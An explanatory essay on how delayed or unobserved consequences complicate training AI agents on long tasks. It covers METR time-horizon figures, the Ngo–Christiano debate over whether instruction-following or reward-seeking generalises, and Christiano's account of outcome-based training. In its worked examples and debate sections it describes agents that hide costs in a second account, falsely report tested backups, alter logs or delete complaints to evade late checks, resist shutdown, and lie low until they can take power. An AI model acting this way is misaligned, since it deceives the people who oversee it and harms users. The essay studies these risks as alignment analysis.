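# Feedback delay and unobserved consequences when AI agents work on long tasks

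## What instructions make checkable, and what long tasks change

Feedback delay is the time between an action and the moment when someone who can correct the agent learns how the action turned out. An *agent* here is an AI system, usually a language model with access to tools, that carries out a task by taking many actions in a row, such as running commands, editing files and reading the results. The *principal* is the person or organisation that gives the agent its instructions and whose wishes it should serve. A *run* is one attempt at a task, from instruction to finish. Research papers also call it a rollout, a trajectory or an episode.

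Feedback delay matters to an old argument about whether to train AI systems to promote something broad and lasting, such as people's long-run wellbeing, or to do what their principals ask. People who favour the second approach often say that instructions give a more checkable signal, because somebody can look at the result and say whether it was what they asked for. That is hard to dispute for a request such as "translate this letter". But agents now take on jobs that last many hours, and developers would like to give them jobs that last weeks or months. Some effects of such jobs will be discovered only long afterwards, or never.

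### How a model learns from instructions

Training on instructions follows a short loop. Someone writes a request, and the model attempts it, often several times. A rater scores each attempt. The rater may be a person, another model working from written guidelines, or a program that checks whether code passes its tests. The score is called the *reward*. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This kind of training is called *reinforcement learning*.

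Many of these algorithms compare each attempt's score with a baseline, such as the average score for all attempts at the same request. The difference is the *advantage estimate*. If the average is 5, an attempt that scored 7 has an advantage estimate of +2 and becomes more likely, while one that scored 4 has −1 and becomes less likely. If the rater gives every attempt the same score, all the advantage estimates are zero and the model learns nothing from that request. So the training loop needs a rater who can tell better attempts from worse ones reasonably soon.

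Raters can more easily judge whether a near-term wish was met, because the person who made the request is there and knows best what they wanted, and because the result exists or soon will. Neither is true of a long-run value. The people whose wellbeing is at stake in thirty years cannot rate today's attempt, and today's raters can only guess what those people would say, so the feedback loop trains the model on guesses.

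The length of a request has little to do with how soon someone can check the answer. A shopkeeper who asks which of two suppliers will still be in business in ten years gets an answer in seconds but cannot check it for a decade. This is one reason to be careful with the word *horizon*, which means how long a task or its consequences last. That length can be measured in human working time, clock time or number of actions, and these measures can differ widely.

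### The hosting bill

Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an agent to cut the shop's cloud-hosting bill by a fifth within three weeks, without harming customers. The agent turns off servers that seem idle, moves the product database to a smaller machine and shifts the backups to cheaper storage. Then it reports that it has finished.

The owner can check the bill at once. The provider shows daily spending, so after three weeks the owner can see whether it has fallen by a fifth. Even this check takes some care, since an agent could reach the target by moving servers to a second account whose invoice the owner never opens. This would be *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the score did not want. The owner can still find this out by looking at the second invoice.

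Outages take months to show. The smaller database copes perfectly well in spring and then fails on the busiest weekend of the autumn.

The backup is worse because nobody needs it until something else breaks, which may not happen for two years. When the shop then tries to restore its orders, it finds half of them missing. By then the developer has long finished training the model that made the change and may have stopped selling it.

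The owner never learns of some results. One group of "idle" servers had been speeding up pages for customers abroad. Without it, the pages load a second slower, and a few of those customers start shopping elsewhere without complaining. The owner sees only a slight drop in sales, which were already fluctuating that month. The lost customers and the damaged backup are both *side effects*, meaning changes the agent caused that were not part of the task.

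The instruction to cut the bill by a fifth within three weeks without harming customers gives a number and a date for the cut, but neither for the harm. Someone who scores the run on the day it ends can check the cut but mostly has to guess about harm to customers, much as they would if the owner had asked for a long-run value.

### Four problems that people run together

An owner who complains of finding out too late could be describing delayed feedback, difficulty identifying what caused a result, a result that came after training, or the last part of something that almost nobody noticed. These problems need different remedies.

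If feedback is only delayed, a developer can still use it to score the agent's work. For example, if the autumn weekend always shows whether the database copes, the developer can wait until then and use the outage record as a good score. But in the meantime the agent may repeat the same mistake in other shops, and the developer can complete the training loop only once or twice a year instead of many times a day.

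Attribution can be hard even without delay. If the owner learns the same evening that the bill has fallen by only 12 per cent, it may still be unclear which of the run's several hundred commands training should discourage. Researchers call the problem of working out which actions caused a run's good or bad result *credit assignment*. A single score for the whole run, used naively, makes every command in it more likely or less likely, whether the command was sensible or foolish. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that work through long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) report that a single reward in training, or a single pass-or-fail check in evaluation, becomes less informative as the number of actions grows. Outside causes make attribution harder still. The autumn outage might be the fault of the small database, the provider, or a television programme that sent four times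 the usual number of visitors to the site.

A late result can help train a model only if it arrives before training ends. A six-week delay is tolerable if the developer will keep training the model for a year, but too long if training stops on Friday. If the result arrives after training, the model that made the mistake learns nothing from it, but the owner can still repair the backups, and the developer can withdraw the model or train its successor better.

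Waiting does not help when results are unobserved. "Unobserved" usually means unobserved by anyone who can correct the agent, since customers who left know why they left. The owner could pay for a survey of former customers, or have an engineer rehearse a full restore from the backups on the day the job ends. Many consequences go unobserved because nobody has paid to observe them. It is therefore useful to separate a *training measurement*, which is cheap enough to score every training run, from a *deployment measurement*, which is affordable only for judging a system already in use. (The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls them "type one" and "type two" measurements.) A shop might buy one customer survey a year, but no developer will buy one for each of a hundred thousand practice runs.

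A developer who trained a model to look after the shop's customers over the long run, rather than to follow instructions, would also miss the customers who leave without saying anything and struggle to tell which of several hundred commands led to a result. Unobserved consequences and attribution are problems for both kinds of training. Delay and the end of training also affect both, but they are more serious for long-run values, because nearly everything such a value refers to happens too late for the developer to use the information. With an instruction, the developer can usually see some of what the principal wanted in time to use it.

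How much of the result can be checked depends on the task. Almost all of the translated letter can be checked, but only the bill and the first few weeks of service can be checked for the hosting job. Hardly anything can be checked for "make this shop thrive for ten years", and an instruction like that is more or less a long-run value. The open question is how much the advantage of instructions over long-run values shrinks as tasks get longer. Showing that instructions can't be checked perfectly doesn't answer it, because no training signal is perfect.

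The answer depends partly on when the rater looks. An *end-of-task check* is a test, grader or review applied once, when the agent says it has finished. In the hosting case, it would cover the bill and little else. *Outcome-based training* rewards the agent for measured results after its actions have taken effect, so the developer might wait for the autumn outage figures before scoring the agent. Under *step approval*, an overseer rewards each action for how good it looks, without waiting for its effects, so an engineer could mark down the move to a smaller database before anything had gone wrong. *Hindsight feedback* is a rating from someone who has seen the consequences, real or simulated. For example, the engineer might watch a simulated autumn weekend before rating the move.

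### How long agents' tasks are now

The best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do. Its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of computing tasks and then gave AI agents the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

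METR gets the figure by fitting a curve for each model. If a task takes a person time *t*, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where *h* and β are the numbers to fit, and β sets how steeply success falls away as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Reading the same curve at p = 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is always shorter. For most tasks *t* is the geometric mean of the times of those contractors who succeeded, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. "Half the time" is a blend, too. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

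The series has risen quickly. The table draws on the 2025 paper, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | 50% time horizon (human working time) | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, behind the first ChatGPT | about 30 seconds | Lee |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 4 minutes | Lee |
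| o1 (December 2024) | about 40 minutes | Lee |
| o3 (2025) | about 110 minutes | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | about 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | Lee, Cotra |

The 2025 paper estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. More recent accounts put the doubling time at about four months.

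The last rows are much less reliable than the first. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 hours to 66. There are few very long tasks, and Cotra notes that METR guessed the human times for these more often than it measured them. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) had enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already solved too much of it for the test to distinguish between them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

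Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, and the way METR scores runs in which the agent cheated also matters. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about the human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. Individual horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to about 28 hours. Equal multiples of human time may also not be equal increases in difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity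 of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

For feedback delay, the figure's omissions matter more than its margin of error. A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a person would need, and METR states that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The figure doesn't count actions, which is how Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon, or measure when anybody learns the results. Suppose that an engineer would need four working days for the hosting job, which is the only part of this example that METR's measure covers. The agent might finish the job in several hours of computing spread over the three weeks, using several hundred commands,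 and people would learn the results after anything from a day (the bill) to two years (the backup).

METR's tasks have almost no feedback delay by design, because they are self-contained and a program can score each run when it ends. METR runs each task six times, for roughly a thousand runs in all, which should in theory take about a day. In practice, an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, some tasks are faulty, and human reviewers go through suspicious runs.

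In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace human workers. He quotes METR's own researchers, who say their tasks differ from real ones in that they are scored automatically, involve no other agents and few scarce resources, and carry little penalty for mistakes. The hosting job differs from METR's tasks in nearly all of these ways. Witkin's conclusion seems too strong, since the benchmark does track progress on a fixed kind of task, but his objection is a reason not to treat the horizon as the length of job an owner could safely hand over.

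OpenAI's internal figures support this. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish real research tasks with no human help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks that take four to eight. So in October the agents finished roughly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, whereas METR had estimated that a model released in February would succeed half the time on 12-hour tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do, and that the gap is widening. Some gap was to be expected, because METR's contractors are new to each task, so a job that takes them 12 hours might take an insider far fewer, and because METR has found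 that agents do worse on messier tasks. These reasons do less to explain why the gap would widen, which is the part of Naam's case that would matter most if it holds up.

METR has since moved towards messier work, and published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models remain weaker where a task calls for judgement. According to the same article, reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. In one of the new tasks, models had to design evaluations that METR could use. No program could score the designs, so METR's researchers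 had to read and rate them, and they found none useful.

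## The case that instruction-following carries over from short tasks to long ones

METR's researchers could rate the agents' evaluation designs by reading them. Nobody can do that for thousands of jobs that each take a year. People who favour training on instructions mostly accept this, but they argue that developers don't need to review long jobs this way, because a model that learns from short tasks what it means to follow an instruction may keep following instructions on long ones.

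Richard Ngo made this argument in 2021 in a written exchange with Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the method of training AI systems on human ratings. Christiano had warned that systems shaped by trial and error would come to pursue whatever people can easily measure. For example, a police force that wants less crime might get a system that reduces the number of reported crimes. Ngo doubted that a goal like that would carry over from short tasks to long ones.

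### One motive for many tasks

Ngo's reason was that lengthening a task usually turns it into a different task. Keeping reported crime down for ten minutes has little to do with keeping it down for a year. Adding to someone's knowledge over ten minutes means telling them things, while over a year it might mean doing original research. Many year-long behaviours are consistent with the same ten-minute training, so the training doesn't determine which one the model will produce. He made an exception for prediction, because predicting is much the same activity however far ahead one predicts.

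Developers could avoid this by training on the long tasks themselves, if they could run enough of them. They could run thousands of year-long tasks in parallel, but each round of training would still take a year. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) that a developer might manage a few tasks that take many calendar months, but perhaps not enough to train on.

Every task, by contrast, involves following instructions. Each request to translate a letter or fix a bug gives the model another example, and developers can add as many simulated tasks as they like. The model has also read a vast amount of text in which people give, obey and misunderstand instructions. Ngo thought these examples could specify the general motive reasonably well, whereas no realistic amount of data would specify "reduce reports of crime". He compared the model to a person new to a field, who can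 soon pursue quite subtle aims there, including ones that are hard to measure, after being told in words what is wanted.

On this view, an agent could handle the hosting job from the previous section even if it had never spent three weeks cutting a bill. It would need to have learned from many shorter jobs that "without harming customers" includes customers nobody is monitoring.

Christiano replied that the comparison with people shows only that a learner can pick up subtle concepts, not that it will care about them. Ngo did not claim to have shown that such agents would be safe. He expected training to contain enough examples to encourage influence-seeking as well.

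Carlsmith's version of the argument is more explicit about what has to go right. First, a developer must get the AI to follow instructions wherever it is safe to test it, using accurate evaluations. The developer must then make sure the AI isn't faking good behaviour during tests, and that the behaviour carries over to situations where the AI could do catastrophic harm. Finally, the instructions must forbid such harm. Carlsmith expects only this last step to be comparatively easy. Still, he asks why an AI that follows instructions robustly in every test and isn't deceiving anyone would suddenly stop following them.

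Carlsmith asks about the move from safe situations to dangerous ones, which overlaps with the move from short tasks to long ones but isn't quite the same. An agent with a year and a budget has more chances to do harm than one with ten minutes. In both cases, if raters can't tell when the AI has lied or cheated, training rewards the lying and cheating, and the examples meant to teach instruction-following are partly examples of something else. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question how far this dishonesty spreads, since an AI that has learned to cheat on its tasks will not necessarily do anything worse.

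### Measurements that no agent trains on

Ngo's second argument relies on deployment measurements using more resources than training measurements. Another participant in the exchange guessed that people could spend 1,000 to 10,000 times as much on a deployment measurement as on a training measurement. For the most powerful systems, Ngo imagined whole academic disciplines, with thousands of people studying the effects for years. Deployment measurements can also be made later. In his main example, people use an agent for some time before they discover that it is doing harm, and they can then withdraw it.

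Ngo argued that an agent will not learn to game a measurement it has never trained on. Suppose the hosting agent is trained on a reviewer's rating from the last day, and a yearly survey of former customers is used only to judge it afterwards. Training may well have taught the agent tricks that please reviewers, such as ending with a confident report, but those tricks do nothing for a customer abroad who left because the pages were slow. Training can't have reinforced any trick for improving survey results, because those results were never used as a reward.

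If the survey still comes out well, that is evidence about the agent's motives. Following instructions would explain good results on both the rating and the survey. A desire for high ratings would explain them only if it extended to people and dates that never came up in training. Ngo claims more generally that the more the two measurements differ, the fewer bad motives can lead to good results on both.

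This works best against tricks an agent has learned through practice. It works less well against an agent that wants to score well in general and can figure out how people will judge it. That agent might send vouchers to the customers most likely to answer the survey, even if it was never trained on a survey. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, has raised the related question of whether an AI that seeks reward will know and care about rewards computed long after a run. If so, a measurement could influence the agent without having been part of its training.

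Ngo accepted that an agent might do well on deployment measurements by deceiving people. He expected such an agent to do so in pursuit of some other goal, and found it hard to imagine one that would go to those lengths without also trying to take power outright. Such an agent would still be dangerous, but in a different way from one that has only learned to please its raters.

### Short checks inside a long task

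Both of Ngo's arguments leave the principal waiting for the agent to finish. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Seth Herd proposes that the agent should keep checking with the principal as it works, an aim he calls "do what I mean and check". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system with broadly human abilities.) He compares the agent to a good employee. When asked to prepare a set of reports for the first time, the employee confirms which reports they will prepare, where the figures will come from and when the reports will be ready. When told to set up a European division, the employee checks with the boss before spending the budget on a plan, even a good one, because each possible plan has different side effects and the boss will want to choose.

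In the hosting job, before moving the database to a smaller machine, the agent would tell the owner that the smaller machine can handle current traffic and ask when traffic is heaviest. The owner, who knows about the autumn weekend, could answer in a minute. The check would happen before the change rather than after the outage, and a three-week job might contain a dozen such checks.

Checks matter more as jobs get longer, because there is more to misunderstand. Herd estimated that the language models of 2024 understood what people meant more than 90 per cent of the time. If a job had 20 points to interpret, and an agent had an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each one right, it would get all 20 right only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20). If the agent tells its principal how it has understood each point, the principal can correct the two or so it has probably got wrong.

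However, the agent has to know when to ask. It turned off the "idle" servers because it thought nobody was using them, so it saw no reason to ask. Herd suggests that the agent should run internal reviews to predict the consequences of a step before taking it. That would help to the extent that its predictions are accurate. He also says that none of this works unless the agent already tries, at least roughly, to do what people tell it.

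Compliance with explicit limits can be checked even sooner. If the owner says "do not delete the backups", a reviewer or a simple program can search the agent's command log for deletions on the day the job ends, without waiting two years for a restore to fail. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motives training is likely to produce, notes that an AI can be motivated directly by properties of its actions instead of by their consequences. A developer who trains on such limits gets a quick and fairly reliable score however long the task lasts.

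But the owner has to choose the right limit. In the hosting example, the agent damaged the backups by moving them, so a search for deletions would have found nothing. "Do not change anything about the backups without asking me" would have covered the move, though the owner would have saved less or had to answer another question. Carlsmith's later essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* mentions a more troubling version of this problem, the "nearest unblocked strategy", in which an AI with some long-term aim looks for the closest route to it that its rules permit. Limits are most useful when someone can name the dangerous actions in advance.

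### What the instruction-giver would rate highly

Christiano's main objection was that the same training examples also fit a different motive, which is to do whatever the instruction-giver would rate highly. When the rater judges correctly, an agent with this motive behaves just like one that follows instructions and gets the same score, so adding more correctly rated examples can't show which motive an agent has.

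Examples in which the rater is wrong favor a motive that the developer did not intend. Suppose that two attempts at a job both leave the backups untested. One admits this and scores 4. The other claims that the test succeeded and scores 7, because the rater has no way of knowing that the claim is false. With an average of 5.5, the honest attempt has an advantage estimate of −1.5 and the false one +1.5, so training makes the false report more likely. *The behavioral selection model* states as a general rule that training pushes against the developer's intended motive where disobeying an instruction can earn a higher reward.

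Christiano also did not think that long tasks would favour the motive Ngo hoped for, which was to follow instructions. If a year-long job is unlike anything in training, it is equally unfamiliar to an agent that follows instructions and to one that wants high ratings. He even thought that "what the person would rate highly if we asked" was better defined than "the spirit of the instructions".

Ngo found this more plausible than the view he had first attributed to Christiano, in which a model learns a separate narrow goal for each task. He argued that during training, a model reads instructions, may ask what they mean, and acts on them, but usually doesn't see the ratings. For much of training it may have no concept of reward at all, much as people evolved without any concept of evolutionary fitness. Because it has to deal with human intentions, its goals are more likely to form around them.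 Ngo admitted that a model would get higher ratings by fooling its raters when it could. But he expected models to be bad at this for most of their training, and to acquire their basic motives before they got better.

Christiano doubted this in 2021, when he thought models were already beginning to respond to quirks of the rating process. The evidence since then favours him on this point. OpenAI reports that versions of several frontier models, saved partway through training, reason explicitly about what their grader wants. This makes it harder to assume that a capable model goes through training without reasoning about how people will score it. It doesn't show that the models pursue high ratings for their own sake, and OpenAI's definition of reward-seeking deliberately leaves that open. Ngo's claim about the early stages may still be right.

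Training also reinforces only what a model tries, so the motive with the highest reward may not always win. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that many current models probably finish training without discovering some of the cheats that would have increased their reward, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from human text.

### How weak is selection by results?

Christiano's second reply was that developers will use deployment measurements when they build the next model. They will try several training methods and choose whichever gives the best results in use. The customer survey then affects which agents developers keep, even if no agent ever trains on it.

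Ngo called this kind of selection "a very weak force". People improve things mainly by designing them deliberately and by quick trial and error over days or weeks. Trial and error with a year between attempts is too slow to contribute much.

A rough calculation shows how weak a training signal a yearly survey provides. Suppose a developer deploys 20 versions of the hosting agent, waits for the survey and keeps the best version. That choice supplies at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A hundred thousand practice runs, each marked pass or fail, supply up to 100,000 bits. Four bits a year are too few to teach an agent elaborate ways of manipulating a survey.

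The same calculation also shows why Christiano wasn't persuaded. He thought that a capable model might already know everything it needed to know about the world, leaving only its motive to be chosen. Choosing between two motives that the model could adopt takes one bit. If so, even a little selection could favour an agent that looks good in surveys over one that serves customers well. Researchers could test this assumption by measuring how much data it takes to shift a model's motives.

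Carlsmith takes a position between them when he discusses tests for *scheming*, in which an AI hides its aims in order to gain power. Training directly on such a test is likely to teach the AI to hide better. Using the test only to check the result can have the same effect, but he expects this to be much less likely and slower. *The behavioral selection model* adds that these checks often conflict with the training reward, so the developer may discard an AI that simply pursues reward.

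Christiano also questioned whether long examples would have to be rare, since collecting 10,000 historical examples of year-long plans seemed quite realistic to him. A developer could use them to train a predictor of how people would judge a plan after a year, and then reward agents according to its predictions. Predicting a verdict is often easier than producing the work. However, historical records show only how the plans that people chose turned out, not what would have followed from an agent's different choices. Christiano put the chance that long-run consequences would be far too expensive to use for training at close to 50/50. He argued that developers would have strong commercial reasons to try training on them, since only longer tasks are worth much. He also argued that an agent trained on results could learn to hide tampering that people discover late.

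### From one month to two years

His third reply was about scale. Suppose training works on tasks lasting from one second to one month. The longest of these tasks is about 2.6 million times as long as the shortest, while a two-year task is only 24 times as long as a one-month task. A model that has learned to group seconds into minutes, minutes into hours and days into weeks might well apply the same procedure to months and years.

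That argument is about ability, and it could be wrong. Fithian found that multiplying the time a task takes a human by the same factor does not raise its difficulty by the same amount each time, which is a reason for caution. But if Christiano is right, Ngo's case may seem stronger, since it also relies on behaviour carrying over from short tasks to long ones.

Christiano disagreed that instruction-following would carry over to long tasks. He thought the pursuit of high scores might carry over instead, so an agent could handle longer tasks without caring about results people can't measure. He asked Ngo to imagine that developers train on human ratings after one week and judge systems in use by ratings after one year, while people really care how they would rate the results after a hundred years. The one-week and one-year ratings differ only in their delay, so an agent could easily go from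 pursuing one to pursuing the other. It might still do badly on the hundred-year rating, and nobody would find out in time.

Ngo replied that good goals are also closely related to the goals an agent pursues on short tasks, so the argument doesn't favour bad ones. He thought the outcome depends on whether the agent carries over its obedience from those tasks or its pursuit of high scores. He also thought Christiano had set too hard a test, since hardly anybody could promise that a system would stay reliable indefinitely. It would be enough if an agent whose good behaviour extends from one week to one year didn't go wrong badly enough to cause a disaster. An agent that people use mainly for separate tasks would have to go very wrong to carry out a systematic plan against them.

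The two disagreed less than this may suggest. Christiano said he often argued that, if people really tried, the chance of getting some good form of generalisation was at least 25 or 50 per cent, but he was equally willing to argue that it was at most 50 or 75 per cent. He was more hopeful about generalisation in a series of small steps, where each model helps to train a slightly more capable successor, than in one large step.

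### Herd's second thoughts

By 2025 Herd had become less confident that instruction-following would be easy to achieve, but more confident that developers would attempt it. Several of the problems he described get worse as tasks get longer.

Training usually rewards a model for carrying out the latest instruction. An agent that prioritizes finishing that instruction above all else has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change it or switch the agent off. This hardly matters for a ten-second translation, but it matters in a three-week job because the owner has plenty of time to change their mind.

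Herd suggested fixing this by making the agent care more about the next instruction than the current one. But then it has a reason to avoid being switched off, since an agent that isn't running can't receive instructions. So he proposed that the agent's first priority be to shut down if told to, its second to stay open to new instructions, and its third to carry out the current one. He admitted that this felt uncomfortably like a clumsy hack, although current models handle ranked goals fairly well.

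Memory is a harder problem. An agent on a long job needs to remember its conclusions, including how it has interpreted its instructions. Suppose that in the first week it decides that "harming customers" means causing outages, and writes that down. From then on it is following a different instruction from the one its owner gave. Herd argued that an agent that reasons about its goals and remembers its conclusions is in effect changing those goals. He had hoped that a single strong motive to follow instructions would limit such changes. But developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and to solve hard problems, and having several goals makes the result much less predictable. If he is right, Ngo also needs to explain what would keep the motive from changing during a long job, even if short tasks do determine it at the start.

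During a long job, it can also become unclear whose instructions the agent should follow. The principal may go on holiday, leave the company or die, and strangers may *jailbreak* the model, getting past its safeguards with carefully worded requests. An agent that follows instructions faithfully will also carry out foolish or malicious ones. Herd still thought that instruction-following might be the best realistic option for the first very capable systems, as a step towards AI that shares human values.

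### Facts and natural generalisations

Experiments could settle much of this dispute. Researchers can count how often agents ask before taking a harmful step, or test whether an agent's interpretation of its instructions shifts during a long run. Developers can measure how closely cheap ratings match expensive surveys.

Ngo's central step is harder to test. He needs "follow instructions" to be a more *natural* generalisation from the training examples than "get high ratings", and he and Christiano agreed that researchers had barely explored what "natural" means here. Ngo judged naturalness by what the model encounters during training, which is mostly instructions, while Christiano asked which motive was better defined. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and needs no unnecessary reasoning about how to reach some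 further end. *The behavioral selection model* lists considerations on both sides. Simplicity may favour one general goal such as reward, while speed may favour a collection of narrow habits. The intended motive may have an early advantage if developers make it prominent, for instance in a written description of how the model should behave. Nobody knows how much weight each consideration deserves, so calling a motive "natural" is currently closer to an educated guess than a finding.

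Watching ordinary behaviour will not show which motive a model has either, since *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that very similar or identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in use. Researchers need situations in which models with different motives would act differently. One proposal is the "honest test", in which developers credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that wants reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency out of it. A model that follows instructions should refuse, but so should one that wants to keep its influence and knows that accepting would expose it.

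## The case that long tasks push developers to train on outcomes

Ngo's hope that an agent won't game late, expensive measurements depends on developers not training on them. Christiano has described how a sensible developer might end up training on them through steps that an ordinary software company would take. The result may be an agent that hides its mistakes for as long as anyone is likely to look for them.

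He gave this account in a comment on *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, an essay by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that takes a more relaxed view. They distinguish work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design, from work like running a company, where nobody can judge a strategy with confidence until the company has tried it. They expect most of AI's power to come from systems with short-term, gradable goals, which also suit current training methods better. They argue that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-range strategy, because so many people affect one another that events soon become unpredictable even for a very clever planner. On this view, developers can have very useful AI without giving it long-term goals, and can avoid much of the trouble with feedback delay.

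Christiano agreed that AI's comparative strength would probably be in short, well-defined decisions. But he thought a developer who wanted only good short-term work could still produce an agent with longer-term aims.

### Reading the code or running it

In his example, a business wants an AI to write good code. The AI knows a lot about code, servers and users, all of it learned from quick feedback, but it may be no better than a person at planning ahead. The business can score the AI's work by reading the code and asking the AI to explain its decisions, or by running the code, checking how much computing power it uses and seeing what users say in the first hour.

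Scoring an AI's proposed actions without carrying them out may handicap it. Companies find it extremely helpful to run their engineers' code, and Christiano thought this matters more when the engineers are better and their managers are less able to evaluate their decisions. He didn't claim to know how large the handicap would be. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which argues for judging how a system works instead of its results, says the fundamental problem is breaking long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own. Until someone solves that problem, the desire for better systems will often push developers towards outcome-based training.

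When the score depends on results, an AI can raise it by writing good code, but also by writing code that alters the logs, deletes complaints or manipulates the users who might complain. Perhaps the business could make its security so strict that only good code scores well, but it would then have to keep defending itself against its own software. Christiano imagined the same problem across the whole economy, with many AIs each able to finish its own short task by undermining the people who check its work. The business would also find it harder to rely on other AIs as checkers, since they might be undermining the people who check them.

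He expected small cases of tampering and didn't think they would matter much. His "wild guess" was a 40 per cent chance that tampering would become a significant problem, soon enough to be relevant, if developers kept using roughly the same techniques.

### What late discovery teaches

Suppose the business finds out weeks later that the AI has been hiding faults. Perhaps someone phones a few users, notices that visitors aren't coming back, or sees that the recorded server load can't be right. The obvious response is to train the AI on these incidents as examples of what not to do. The tampering that people found will then quickly disappear.

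Christiano pointed out that this improvement has two possible explanations. The AI may have learned not to tamper with measurements, or it may have learned to avoid only the tampering that people would catch later.

The improvement is ambiguous because late checks can catch some kinds of tampering more often than others. In the previous section's example, an honest report of an untested backup scored 4 and a false one scored 7. Let *p* be the chance that someone later exposes the false report, and suppose the developer then changes its score to 0. A false report now scores 7(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 4 whenever *p* is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. If late checks expose 80 per cent of faked user reviews but only 10 per cent of altered logs, then faking reviews scores 1.4 on average and altering logs scores 6.3, so training discourages fake reviews but still encourages altered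 logs. The developer could make the score for exposed tampering negative, but it would have to be below −23 before altering logs scored worse on average than honesty, and no penalty would discourage tampering that nobody ever finds.

Christiano compared this to *overfitting*, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of the pattern behind them. The developer wants an AI that does nothing bad, but trains it on whether anyone eventually noticed something bad. An AI can therefore do extremely well in training while still doing bad things that nobody notices.

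Developers normally detect overfitting by testing a model on examples they kept out of training. A business could set aside late-discovered incidents for the same purpose, much as Ngo proposed. But a business that finds a serious fault this way will want to train it out, and after that the same test provides much weaker evidence about whether the model has overfit.

The AI also has to look further ahead than before. To avoid detection for six weeks, it must take account of what people will check in six weeks, even if the business only ever wanted working code by this evening. It needn't be a brilliant long-range planner, because it can use its short-range skills, such as rewriting logs, to stop people from finding the fault. If the business trains out every problem that it can find and correct, then in the end the only problems left will be ones it can't correct. Christiano's extreme case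 is one in which AI systems have permanently taken power away from people. (Step approval, as David Lindner explains on the podcast AXRP (2025), is a proposal for removing the incentive to set up such multi-step schemes.)

### Keeping the agents that look clean

The same thing could happen even if nobody trains on the incidents. Christiano imagined a population in which 95 per cent of AI systems have short-term goals and 5 per cent have long-term ones. The short-term systems take every opportunity to tamper, so people catch and remove them. The long-term systems behave well for now because they have more to lose, so people keep them.

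Suppose a business starts with 95 short-term tamperers and 5 patient agents, and late reports expose four-fifths of the remaining short-term tamperers each year. After one year, 19 short-term tamperers are left. After two years, about 4 are left, so the patient agents are in the majority.

Choosing the best of 20 versions gives a developer 4.3 bits of information, which is too little to teach an agent an elaborate trick but enough to single out a kind of agent that makes up one-twentieth of the population. So Ngo can be right that selection is a weak force, and the business may still end up with the wrong agents if patient ones already exist. Christiano used 5 per cent as an illustration, not as an estimate of how common patient agents are.

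His example also leaves out agents that never tamper because they are honest, and late reports wouldn't remove them either. If the business started with five honest agents and five patient ones, it would still have five of each after every tamperer had gone. Late discovery can't change that ratio, so much depends on how often training produces honest agents, which brings back the dispute about natural generalisations.

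### Would firms notice?

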